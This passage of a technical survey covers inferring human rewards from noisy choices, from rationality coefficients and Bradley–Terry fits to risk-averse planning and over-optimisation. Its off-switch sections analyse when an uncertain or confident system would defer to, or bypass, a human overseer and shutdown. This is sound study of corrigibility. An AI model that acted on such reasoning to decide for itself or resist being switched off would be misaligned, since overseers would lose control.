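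That advice suits an analyst who only needs to find the best option, but it is less safe when the size of a gap matters, because assuming too low a β exaggerates gaps. If a person has β = 2.20 and a gap of 1, an analyst who assumes β = 0.5 will infer a gap of 4.4. One of the paper's propositions seems to rule this out, but its proof omits the denominator of the choice rule, which depends on the reward function. The proposition states that for a person who never errs, the true reward function has maximum likelihood whatever β the analyst assumes. But if the true gap is 0.2 and the person picks A, a candidate reward function with a gap of 1 has a higher likelihood at β = 1, 0.73 against 0.55.

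Real mistakes are often systematic, so Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people who undervalued later rewards, attended mainly to the most intense moments, or overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Fitting β reduced regret for the first two biases but not for optimism. For optimistic people, the best β varied from one reward function to another, so a β calibrated on one task did not carry over to the next. When the simulated people were extremely short-sighted, the Boltzmann rule fitted their behaviour closely, but about equally well with every reward function tested, so the close fit was no evidence that the inferred rewards were right.

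### Several kinds of feedback from one person

People may compare two routes reliably but steer a robot badly. If the rewards are the same in both tasks, the analyst can estimate how much more reliable the comparisons are. Suppose a person picks route A over route B 90 per cent of the time in comparisons, but takes A only 60 per cent of the time when steering between them. The log-odds are 2.20 and 0.41, so β is 5.4 times as high for comparisons. This gives only the ratio of the two β values, and the analyst still needs a known reward to set the scale.

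The rationality coefficient β affects which kind of feedback is worth requesting. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative feedback when β was high, and comparisons were when β was low, even if both had the same β. A demonstrator with a low β picks almost at random from a huge set of behaviours, most of which reveal little about the reward, whereas the analyst can choose an informative pair of behaviours for a comparison.

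A user study with seven people supported the method. Each person gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five known reward functions. Slippery controls made demonstrating hard. The researchers treated one reward function at a time as unknown and estimated β from the other four. The fitted β improved inference from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The improvement was especially large when the system chose which kind of feedback to request. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to get people to pursue a reward function that is not their own.

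### Several annotators

Annotators who share the same rewards may still differ in care. If annotator a has rationality coefficient βₐ, then

log-odds of i over j for annotator a = βₐ (r(i) − r(j)).

One annotator's log-odds must therefore be a constant multiple of another's. If one has log-odds of 2 for A over B and 1 for B over C, and another has 1 and 0.5, the first annotator's β is twice the second's. To estimate such a model, an analyst can set one annotator's β to 1, fit the rewards, fit the other annotators' β values to those rewards, and repeat until the estimates stop changing. *Relatively Rational* proposes joint estimation of this kind and shows that it identifies the ratios between annotators' β values without calibration data. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses a scale on which 1 is an ideal Bradley–Terry annotator and 0 is one who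 labels at random.

Treating everyone as equally careful distorts the inferred rewards. Suppose half the answers come from people with β = 2 and half from people with β = 0.5. For a gap of 1, the better option wins 75 per cent of the pooled comparisons, and for a gap of 4 it wins 94 per cent. An analyst who assumes a single β concludes that the larger gap is 2.5 times the smaller one, when it is four times.

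Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) find in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that less rational teachers are often more informative, so the most careful annotator is not always the best one to ask. If A is slightly better than B, a perfectly rational teacher always picks A, which reveals the order but not the size of the gap. A less rational teacher sometimes picks B, which reveals that the gap is small.

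The Fisher information that one answer carries about a gap g is β²σ(βg)σ(−βg). For a gap of 1, this is 0.44 at β = 2.4, where the teacher errs 8 per cent of the time, and 0.0045 at β = 10. One answer at β = 2.4 therefore gives as much information about the gap as roughly 97 answers at β = 10. A higher β is still preferable for learning only which option is better.

For each teacher, Barnett and colleagues calculate how accurate the analyst's belief would be, on average, after one more answer from that teacher, and then ask the teacher with the best result. They report that this beats always asking the most rational teacher. They also warn against choosing teachers by how many reward functions an answer would rule out, because a higher β rules out more without necessarily making the belief more accurate. The method assumes that each teacher's β is known in advance. If it isn't, a mistake could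 mean either that the options differ little in reward or that the teacher is careless.

### Behaviour alone cannot separate rewards from planning errors

Estimating β assumes that people follow the Boltzmann rule. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what happens without any such assumption. They describe a person as a pair consisting of a reward function and a *planner* that turns reward functions into behaviour. If somebody drinks tea instead of coffee every morning, at least three such pairs explain this perfectly.

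| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Takes tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always produces the observed behaviour. More observation cannot identify the reward function, since the theorem holds even when the analyst already knows what the person would do in every situation. The loss can also be large, because whatever a system does on the person's behalf, some reward function compatible with the behaviour gives the system at least half the maximum possible regret.

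Scientists usually resolve such problems by preferring simpler explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show that preferring simplicity doesn't solve the problem here. A short program can construct each of the three pairs in the table from the behaviour alone, so all three are nearly as simple as any explanation can be. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

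They also argue that the explanation we would call reasonable is more complex than these, because it must include details of human bias that cannot be identified as mistakes from behaviour alone. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This last step is a conjecture, and all the results depend on using a programming language without built-in oddities.

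The remedy is a *normative assumption*, a premise about rewards or planning that cannot be learned from observation. People often agree about what others want and where they have gone wrong, so Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share such premises. In the example, the premise that people do not act against their own interests removes the second pair, and the premise that they respond to rewards at all removes the third. The Boltzmann rule with positive β includes both premises. Calibration also requires the normative assumption that a person plans in the same way for an assigned reward as for their own.

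### How wrong the model can be

No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred rewards. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging and one encouraging result on this question, both for maximum-likelihood estimates from demonstrations.

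The discouraging result concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a wheel. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, one can construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, measured by relative entropy, and for whom the demonstrated actions are the most likely ones. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible. The hypothetical person's behaviour differs from the model only at the exact actions in the data. This barely affects the relative entropy but completely changes the likelihood of the demonstrations. Real people are unlikely to behave this way.

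The encouraging result requires the log-likelihood, as a function of the reward parameters, to be curved by at least some constant c everywhere. The expected squared error is then at most 2/c times the average relative entropy between the person's behaviour and the model. In the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, c is the smallest value of σ(g)σ(−g) over the reward gaps g that the analyst allows. The multiplier 2/c is about 10 if gaps can reach 1 and about 300 if they can reach 5. The guarantee weakens when gaps are large because people then make too few mistakes to reveal the size of the gap.

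Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing a lunar-lander game and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. The researchers mixed this policy with near-optimal play in varying proportions to make models of increasing accuracy. The error in the inferred position of the pad fell steadily as the model approached the human policy. This is reassuring, but the test had one unknown parameter and moved the model directly towards the human policy.

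Chan, Critch and Dragan, in *Human irrationality* (2021), are less optimistic about the default model. In their simulations, inference got much worse when the learner assumed the Boltzmann rule but people were irrational in a different way. Assuming the right kind of irrationality was often enough, even with the wrong strength. Skalse and Abate count a modelling mistake as harmless if the learner still finds a reward function equivalent to the true one. By that standard, a wrong β does no harm to a ranking when nothing else fixes the scale of the rewards, but ignoring short-sightedness can reverse the ranking. For example, a learner that ignores it may infer that a person who takes £5 today over £50 next year values £5 more than £50.

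### One person's noise and other people's opinions

If A wins 60 per cent of comparisons with B in data pooled across people, each person may lean slightly towards A, or 60 per cent of people may always prefer A and the rest always prefer B. More careful questioning would help in the first case, but in the second it would only confirm that people disagree.

Asking people the same question twice can show whether they choose randomly or have fixed opinions. A person's two answers match 52 per cent of the time if everyone picks A with probability 0.6 independently each time, but always match if opinions are fixed. Some time should pass before the question is repeated, since people may otherwise repeat the answer they remember.

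Without repeated questions or records of who answered, pairwise comparisons may not be enough to distinguish differing preferences from random choice. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A-B-C and the other half ranks them C-B-A. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if everyone chose at random. Full rankings would reveal the difference, because B would always come second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons cannot identify hidden types of annotator and that rankings of at least three options are necessary.

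Another approach is to fit several reward functions at once. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) use a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, each with its own rewards and a share of the choices. For pooled human answers to dilemmas about whom a runaway car should spare, they estimate 2.6 effective orderings (the exponential of the entropy of the shares). Most of the paper concerns language models' own choices, for which they rejected a single noisy ordering in nearly every case across seven models and four tasks. The mixture predicts choices, but it does not show whether each ordering corresponds to a group of people or to a criterion that the same people sometimes apply.

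### Pooled comparisons amount to a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input, such as who answered or which instructions they had. They prove that when there is hidden context, fitting one Bradley–Terry reward function to everyone's comparisons ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating the others.

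This follows from the earlier result that the fit matches each option's win total. When all pairs are equally common, expected wins increase with reward, so options with more wins get higher rewards. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) points out that the theorem fixes the order of the scores but not their sizes.

The Borda count agrees with the ranking by average reward if the hidden context adds independent random variation of the same kind to every option. Otherwise the two rankings can conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school students on college and can mention the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Suppose 80 per cent of users have high incomes and find other information better by 1, while the rest find the grant information better by 20. The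 grant information is better by 3.2 on average, but it loses four comparisons in five, so its inferred reward is 1.39 lower than the alternative's. No method can always avoid this conflict, because populations with different average rewards can produce identical comparisons.

An option's Borda count is also its average percentile among all options, taken over people or contexts. In one of the paper's simulations, options numbered from 0 to 0.8 have a reward equal to their number. Options from 0.8 to 1 have a reward of either twice their number or zero, depending on a hidden coin toss. Option 0.9 therefore has an average reward of 0.9, but its Borda count is only 0.5, the same as option 0.4's. Doubling its reward raises its percentile by only a few points, far less than cutting the reward to zero lowers it. This insensitivity to extremes hurts the low-income students, though in other settings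 it can protect a majority from a minority with extreme preferences. People can also gain influence under a Borda count by misreporting their preferences.

### Estimating the disagreement

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, which gives each option a distribution of rewards instead of a single number. In one version, option a has a normal distribution with mean μ(a) and standard deviation s(a), and the probability of preferring a to b is

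Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

where Φ is again the cumulative standard normal distribution. Another version spreads probability over a fixed list of reward values.

These distributions describe how much judgements vary with the hidden context. Unlike a posterior over reward functions, they do not narrow to a point as data accumulate. They also leave the scale of reward undetermined, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the formula unchanged. The ratio r² does not depend on scale. It is the share of the total variance in reward that comes from differences between the options' means, and a low value suggests hidden context.

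The researchers tested the method on a public set of comparisons of chatbot answers, in which some annotators were told to judge helpfulness and others harmlessness. With normal distributions, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined, although the model's input did not include which instruction applied. They then compared safe and harmful answers to prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards.

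| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution over a list of values, average reward | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same distribution, lowest 1 per cent | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Estimating a distribution of rewards for each answer did not help when the researchers judged answers by their average reward. Results improved when they judged each answer by the bottom 1 per cent of its distribution, which penalises answers that some annotators would strongly reject. They tested only the reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

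### Tests on language-model comparisons

Large public records of votes between chatbots make it possible to test the Bradley–Terry model directly. In *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, Makur and Singh (2025) fit the model to half of a record and measure how far the win rates in the other half depart from its predictions. A departure counts as significant if it exceeds 95 per cent of those in data simulated from the model. They applied the test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots, and repeated it with many random splits. About 10 per cent of the results were significant with few chatbots, rising to about 60 per cent with 21. Because the test records which answer came first, a general preference for the first answer would also count against the model.

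In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used 1.8 million Arena votes to test whether the same β fits pairs of related and unrelated chatbots. They multiplied the log-odds by a factor k that could differ between the two kinds of pair, which amounts to letting β depend on the pair. A separate k for every pair would fit almost anything, so they tied k to family relationships they had recorded before looking at the votes. Relative to unrelated chatbots, k was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7 per cent of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, compared with the 60.3 per cent predicted from their results against other chatbots.

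One explanation is that people misjudge similar answers in similar ways, so the errors cancel and the remaining differences are easier to see. The usual derivation of the Bradley–Terry model excludes this effect because it assumes independent errors. The estimates depend somewhat on how ties are treated, and the factor for versions falls to 1.21 when the analysis includes all ties. Correcting for k barely changes the order of the leaderboard, but without the correction the predicted log-odds between relatives are about 9 per cent too small in magnitude.

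The problem could be worse for reward models, because developers often collect comparisons between two answers from the same chatbot. Bakshi and colleagues treat this as an open hypothesis. In one set of human judgements of summaries, k was 1.17 for pairs from the same source, but the training portion on its own did not show the effect.

### Signs of a bad fit

An analyst with a smaller record can look for the same problems.

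| Sign | How to look for it | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles, or a narrow majority where the model predicts a wide one | Compare the observed win rate of each pair with the fitted rate | Several criteria, or several people |
| Mistakes that stay common when the gap is large | Include some questions with obvious answers | Inattention or random clicking |
| Residuals that depend on who answered | Fit everyone together, then compare each person's answers with the fit | A different β if the preferences are only stronger or weaker, different rewards if some are reversed |
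| Similar options that separate too sharply | Let β differ between similar and dissimilar pairs | Shared errors |

Inattention has a simple remedy. Chawla and colleagues assume that a person chooses at random with probability α and follows the Bradley–Terry model otherwise:

P(A over B) = α/2 + (1 − α) σ(β (r(A) − r(B))).

With α = 0.1, the worse option has at least a 5 per cent chance of being chosen, however large the gap in reward. One answer can therefore change the odds between two reward functions by a factor of at most 19. Without α, the fit can account for a mistake on an easy question only by lowering β or shrinking the gap.

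A small number of judgements is often not enough to tell whether the model fits. No reward function exactly reproduces the thirty judgements of answers A, B and C, but a likelihood-ratio test of the Bradley–Terry model gives a statistic of 3.69 and a p-value of about 0.055, just short of the usual threshold for rejecting the model. With twice as many judgements at the same rates, the test would clearly reject it.

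Failing to reject a model is not evidence that it holds, however. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) therefore starts by assuming that the preferences are *not* transitive, in the weak sense that a majority for A over B and one for B over C should imply one for A over C. Rejecting that assumption at the 5 per cent level requires a statistic above 4.23, and the thirty judgements give 0.40. If the choice rates stayed the same, the person would have to judge each pair a little over 100 times to establish even that A, B and C have a consistent order.

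## Acting on the inferred distribution

A system that maximises expected reward and can learn nothing more needs only the mean of its reward distribution. The expected reward of an option c is

Σ p(r) r(c) = r̄(c),

where r̄ is the average reward function. Two distributions with the same average lead to the same choice, however different their spreads. In the three-hypothesis example, where the gap between r(A) and r(B) is −1, 0 or +1, an expected margin of 0.5 gives probabilities of 0.12, 0.27 and 0.62. A system with that distribution chooses A. So does a system that is certain the gap is 0.5, and both expect to gain 0.5 by it. The effort of finding the most spread-out distribution has had no effect on what the system does.

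The spread of the inferred distribution starts to matter when the system can ask another question before acting, act more cautiously than it would if it maximized the mean reward, or leave the decision to someone who knows the answer.

### Asking another question

Jeon and colleagues propose asking for whichever feedback has the highest expected information gain. For a question with possible answers c, this is

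I = Σ p(r) Σ P(c | r) ln(P(c | r) / P(c)),

where P(c) is the probability of answer c averaged over the reward distribution. The gain is high when the system cannot predict the answer but would be able to if it knew the reward function. It is zero when every candidate reward function makes the same prediction. In the example, one more comparison of A and B by a person with β = 1 has an expected gain of 0.054, or 0.08 bits.

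More information doesn't always lead to a better choice. If the person answers B, the average gap falls from 0.50 to 0.21, but the system still chooses A, as it would have after the other answer. A single question therefore adds nothing to its expected reward. Two answers for B in a row would reverse the choice. This happens 17 per cent of the time, so two questions add 0.018 on average. A system that looked only one question ahead and valued only reward would never ask the first one. Maximising information gain avoids this problem, but it can also waste a person's time on differences that affect no decision.

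Jeon and colleagues tested question selection on eight simulated maps of 25 by 25 squares, four for learning and four for testing. The reward of a square was a weighted sum of its red, green and blue values, with unknown weights. Each question was a request either for a demonstration between one of ten pairs of start and goal points on each map, or for a comparison of two trajectories. They ran ten rounds of questions and averaged the results over 50 true reward functions. They compared three systems, which could ask for only demonstrations, only comparisons, or either.

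Demonstrations were more informative at first but soon stopped helping, while comparisons were slower but eventually more precise. The system that could use both had lower average and maximum regret on the test maps than the one with demonstrations alone, and it needed fewer questions than the one with comparisons alone. Demonstrations probably help more at first because each one selects a trajectory from a very large set, which can rule out many reward functions at once. When all the remaining reward functions have the same best trajectories, another demonstration rules out nothing, but comparing two worse trajectories can still rule some out.

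The simulated person never made a mistake, and the system treated every answer as a hard constraint. It also estimated how many reward functions would remain instead of calculating information gain. The estimate used the average case for demonstrations and the worst case for comparisons, which favours demonstrations. The result may not hold for careless people, since Ghosal and colleagues found comparisons more informative when β was low. The system also counted every question equally, although demonstrations and comparisons can take very different amounts of a person's time. Jeon and colleagues point out that the formula can easily include such differences.

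Their case study of a robot arm suggests that a system can stop asking for feedback once the reward functions that still fit it lead to equivalent behavior. The arm had to trade efficiency against its distance from a table and from a person. The designer first wrote a reward function that worked in two training environments, then improved one of the robot's trajectories, and finally compared two others. Several reward functions still fitted all of this feedback, but they led to equivalent trajectories in the two training environments and two new ones, so further questions could have narrowed the distribution without changing what the arm did there.

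### Caution in unfamiliar situations

After the first step of that case study, the designer's reward function worked in training, but many others that fitted equally well behaved very differently in the new environments. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a hand-written reward function as evidence about the true one, not as an instruction to follow everywhere. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the assumption behind the method: designers are likely to choose a reward function if it produces behaviour with high *true* reward in the training environment. In Boltzmann form, the probability of writing r̃ when the true reward function is r is

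P(r̃ | r) ∝ exp(β × average of r over the behaviour that r̃ produces in training).

Bayes' rule then gives a distribution over true reward functions. If the training map contains no lava, the written reward function provides no evidence about lava's reward, so the distribution over that reward stays as wide as the prior.

Suppose that each step has a reward of −1 and that a route across two squares of lava is four steps shorter than the route around them. The reward for a square of lava is −5, 0 or +5 with equal probability. The average is zero, so a system that maximises expected reward crosses the lava to save four steps. A system that maximises worst-case reward takes the longer route, because the lava could reduce the reward by 10 and the shorter route adds back only 4.

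"Inverse Reward Design" tests this idea in a simulated world called Lavaland, where a robot should reach a target quickly while avoiding grass and lava. The designer's reward function worked well on a training map without lava, but the test map contained lava. The robot had an explicit feature for lava in two versions of the experiment and had to reason from raw observations in two harder ones. With inverse reward design and risk-averse planning, it avoided the lava even in the harder versions. However, the same caution would make it avoid unfamiliar terrain that the designer would have liked.

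Different ways of being risk-averse can give different results. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) mentions maximising the worst-case reward of each state or of each whole trajectory, or comparing each state with a baseline. Suppose that two unfamiliar terrains have rewards of +5 and −5, but the robot doesn't know which is which. A route that crosses one square of each has a total reward of zero either way, so its worst case as a whole trajectory is zero. If the robot instead takes the worst case separately for each square, the route scores −10.

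The baseline matters because preference feedback doesn't determine the constant in each reward function. These constants don't affect which option has the highest mean reward, but they can affect which has the best worst case. Suppose that A and B are worth 3 and 0 under one reward function, and 0 and 1 under another. Both options have a worst case of zero. Adding 10 to both rewards in the second function makes the worst cases 3 for A and 0 for B, whereas subtracting 10 makes them −10 and −9. The cautious choice changes from A to B, even though the person's predicted choices stay the same. The analyst can remove the ambiguity by setting one familiar option, such as doing nothing, to zero under every reward function, but has to justify using that option as the baseline.

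A less extreme rule uses the *conditional value at risk* at level α, which is the average outcome in the worst fraction α of cases, instead of the single worst case. Under the expected-margin distribution, every gap in the worst tenth is −1, so a system that uses α = 0.1 would not choose A over a safe default worth the same as B. At α = 0.5 it would be indifferent. After a Bayesian update on ten answers for A, the worst tenth averages 0.78, and the system would choose A. Under the expected-margin distribution, more answers would never make the system less cautious.

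*A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) applies conditional value at risk to systems that learn from a fixed set of comparisons and cannot ask for more. People compare some trajectories much less often than others, which leaves the rewards of those trajectories uncertain. The method learns a prior for each trajectory from its wins and losses, fits a distribution of rewards, and trains a policy to maximise the average of the worst cases. In the tests below, the researchers added random disturbances to part of each environment and measured how long the system spent there. The worst tenth is the worst ten of 100 test episodes.

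| Task | Method | Average reward | Worst tenth | Steps in the risky region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second of three mazes | Standard | 63.2 | 42.3 | 121.2 |
| | Risk-sensitive | 65.4 | 53.1 | 5.2 |
| Simulated ant robot | Standard | −1,815 | −3,092 | 58.4 |
| | Risk-sensitive | −1,896 | −2,215 | 21.8 |
| Simulated swimming robot | Standard | −2,822 | −4,513 | 332.9 |
| | Risk-sensitive | −2,913 | −3,498 | 113.6 |

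One variant kept the reward distribution but maximised the ordinary average. For the ant, it scored −1,768 on average and −2,635 in the worst tenth, so being cautious lowered the average by 128 points but raised the worst-tenth score by 420. The results varied a lot between the four training runs, especially in the first maze. The researchers also trained two language models on comparisons that prioritised safety. They report that their method produced fewer harmful answers than standard training on 280 test prompts in 14 categories of harm, as judged by GPT-4o.

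These experiments suit the method well because their design made data scarce in the dangerous region. The random disturbances made trajectories there more varied, so each one appeared in fewer comparisons. If people had compared many trajectories through a dangerous region, the inferred reward there would have been less uncertain, and this kind of caution would have given less protection. The fitted spread also isn't a Bayesian posterior, because training pulls every sampled reward towards the most probable value, which on its own would shrink the spread to nothing.

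### Leaving the decision to a person

A system can let someone who knows which of the cases is real decide, instead of guessing. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a robot that can act, shut itself down, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, a human either lets it act or switches it off. The robot's objective is to maximise the human's reward, but it is uncertain how much reward the action would produce.

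Let the gap g be the payoff of acting and 0 the payoff of shutting down. A perfectly rational overseer allows the action only if g is positive, so waiting has an expected value of E[max(g, 0)]. Its advantage over acting at once is

E[max(g, 0)] − E[g] = E[max(−g, 0)],

the average loss that the overseer prevents. Under the expected-margin distribution, waiting is worth 0.62 and acting is worth 0.50, so the overseer's decision adds 0.12. After ten Bayesian answers for A, a gap of −1 has a probability of only 0.00004, and the overseer adds 0.00004. Stuart Russell gives a version with continuous payoffs. An assistant wonders whether to book an expensive hotel whose value to its user could be anything from −40 to 60 with equal probability. Booking is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 18.

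Overseers make mistakes too. If the overseer follows the Boltzmann choice rule, they allow the action with probability σ(βg), and the comparison changes:

| Reward distribution | Act | Wait for a perfect overseer | Wait, β = 3 | Wait, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected margin of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Bayes, one answer for A | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Bayes, ten answers for A | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.72 |

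In this example, waiting is better only if the overseer's odds of deciding correctly are higher than the system's odds that the gap is +1 and not −1. After n answers for A from a person with β = 1, the system's odds are exp(n) to 1, so the overseer would need a β above n. The overseer's decision counts as one more answer, and if it is no more reliable than each of the previous ten, it can't outweigh them. A system that maximises expected reward would ask for the overseer's opinion and then make the decision itself.

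*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) recasts the problem as a formal game in which chance decides the reward. It also allows some probability that the human is irrational, meaning they always make the worse decision. With the expected-margin distribution, waiting remains the better choice as long as that probability is below 16 per cent. After ten Bayesian answers, the limit is about 1 in 22,000.

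Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, call a human who always picks the worse option unrealistic. In their version, the human first sends the robot a list of preferences, and the robot learns a distribution from it. The human perceives the value of each option with a normal error of standard deviation σ. If the robot's distribution for the gap is normal with mean μ and standard deviation s, waiting is worth

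μ Φ(μ/S) + (s²/S) φ(μ/S), with S = √(s² + 2σ²),

where Φ and φ are again the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal. Acting is worth μ. With μ = 0.5 and σ = 1, waiting is worth 0.53 if s = 1, so the robot waits. It is worth only 0.38 if s = 0.5, so the robot acts. If the robot is certain of the gap, waiting is worth less than acting for any positive gap, because the human's mistakes can only do harm.

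Benavoli and colleagues conclude that uncertainty is necessary for a robot to stay under the supervision of an imperfect human. It isn't sufficient, as s = 0.5 shows. They also show that if asking carries a penalty, a robot without uncertainty never asks, even if the human is perfectly rational. In the example with ten Bayesian answers, any penalty above 0.00004 would stop the robot from asking a perfect overseer.

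The researchers ran 1,000 simulations to test whether approximate uncertainty is good enough. In each one, the robot learned from 30 noisy preferences and then acted, did nothing or waited for the human. They compared four ways of calculating the robot's belief. One kept only the most probable reward function, as a standard neural network does. Two used normal approximations to the posterior, and the last sampled from the exact posterior, which is skewed. The robot with a single reward function never waited, which follows from the mathematics. The other three made similar decisions, with the sampling method closest to the optimum. The simulations are therefore more useful as evidence that rough approximations can work. However, the robots were given the family of functions that the human's preferences came from and told how noisy those preferences were.

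Feedback can make an overseer look less reliable than they are. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person who has to choose between two *incomparable* options, such as a kinder answer and a more accurate one, will look careless to the robot if their choice varies from day to day. The robot then has less reason to wait for the person's decision, even though the person may know exactly what is at stake. Letting people say they can't choose would avoid this error.

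### When the uncertainty runs out

The falling value of waiting underlies a well-known objection to building safe systems on uncertainty about rewards. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the dispute between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which raised the objection, and Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI. A system that is uncertain about people's wishes has a reason to let them switch it off, but an even better reason to learn those wishes by observing people. Once it has learned all it can, it no longer has that reason to let them switch it off.

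If the system has learned the right reward function, this is harmless, because the system does what the overseer would have allowed. It is dangerous if the system has become certain of something false. An Astral Codex Ten post describes an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only of the colour. It has a reason to ask people about colours, but no answer could stop it from making paperclips, because all of its candidate reward functions reward them. A wrong β or choice set can also produce false confidence.

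Defenders of reward uncertainty reply that, despite the objection, uncertainty still has other benefits, such as caution and a reason to ask questions while learning. That seems right, but they are conceding that uncertainty can't replace a sound model of people, and researchers who want an off switch usually want it in case that model is wrong.

Under the expected-margin distribution, a perfect overseer is still worth 0.12 after a thousand answers, which appears to avoid the problem, but this permanent doubt comes from a margin that the analyst made up. If the system should accept being switched off whatever it believes, it is clearer to state that directly. Benavoli and colleagues do this by giving the shutdown instruction priority over any amount of task reward.

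Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, examine what can happen when a very capable agent pursues a fixed, imperfect reward function. They prove a lower bound on how much information that function must contain about the true one for the result to be safe:

information ≥ D / p.

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a fully informed agent could bring about any one outcome. D is the relative entropy between two coin tosses. The first coin's chance of heads is the level of reward that counts as safe, and the second coin's chance is roughly the reward an agent would get by pursuing an arbitrary goal. If these chances are 0.5 and 0.01, and p is one in a million, the designer must supply at least 2.3 million bits. Each comparison of two options provides at most one bit.

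This result still applies to an agent that has a reward distribution if the agent stops learning and acts on the mean, because the mean is a fixed reward function. The proof begins with reward functions of this kind. The theorem depends heavily on its assumption that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, which rules out learning about one outcome from another. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting groups of similar outcomes share a reward, and argue that this would help little because similar outcomes are probably about equally hard to reach. But the rewards of different groups remain independent. If a few shared factors determine most of what people value, the designer might need far less information.

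They suggest two remedies. One is to keep learning people's preferences while the agent acts, which preserves some of the uncertainty that makes waiting worthwhile. The other is to limit how far the agent moves from a base distribution P₀ over courses of action, using

P(π) ∝ P₀(π) exp(λ × inferred reward of π).

A theorem guarantees that, under mild conditions, some inferred reward function and some positive λ give a better result than the base distribution, even if the reward function contains very little information. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that λ.

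### Entropy of behaviour and entropy of rewards

Limits on a policy often use the policy's entropy, which measures how varied the system's behaviour is. The entropy of a reward distribution instead measures how unsure the system is about what people want. A common training objective adds a policy-entropy bonus with weight τ to the expected reward. The best policy is then the Boltzmann choice rule for r̄, with β = 1/τ. This policy acts randomly, but for a given r̄ it does not change with the system's uncertainty about the reward. For example, with τ = 1 and an average gap of 0.5, the system chooses A 62 per cent of the time whether or not it is certain of the gap.

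Developers of language models more often penalise the trained model's relative entropy from a reference model, usually an earlier version of the same model. The best policy is then proportional to π_ref(c) exp(r̄(c)/τ). An entropy bonus is the special case in which the reference is uniform, and almost all texts drawn from a uniform distribution are gibberish.

For example, suppose the reward model assigns a reward of 1 to a sensible answer and mistakenly assigns 3 to a nonsensical one, which the reference model produces 0.1 per cent of the time. With τ = 1, training with the reference penalty raises the probability of the nonsensical answer to only 0.7 per cent, while training with the entropy bonus raises it to 88 per cent, because the bonus does not depend on which answers were plausible before training.

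*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) compared an entropy bonus with the reference penalty by training language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise posts. It looked for *over-optimisation*, in which the score from the reward model keeps rising while the summaries get worse. GPT-4o-mini judged the summaries against reference summaries. At a learning rate that worked well with the reference penalty, all three models over-optimised with an entropy bonus, whatever the bonus's weight. At a tenth of that learning rate, the smallest model improved, but it did about as well without the bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model still over-optimised, even at half that lower rate, and never improved on its starting point.

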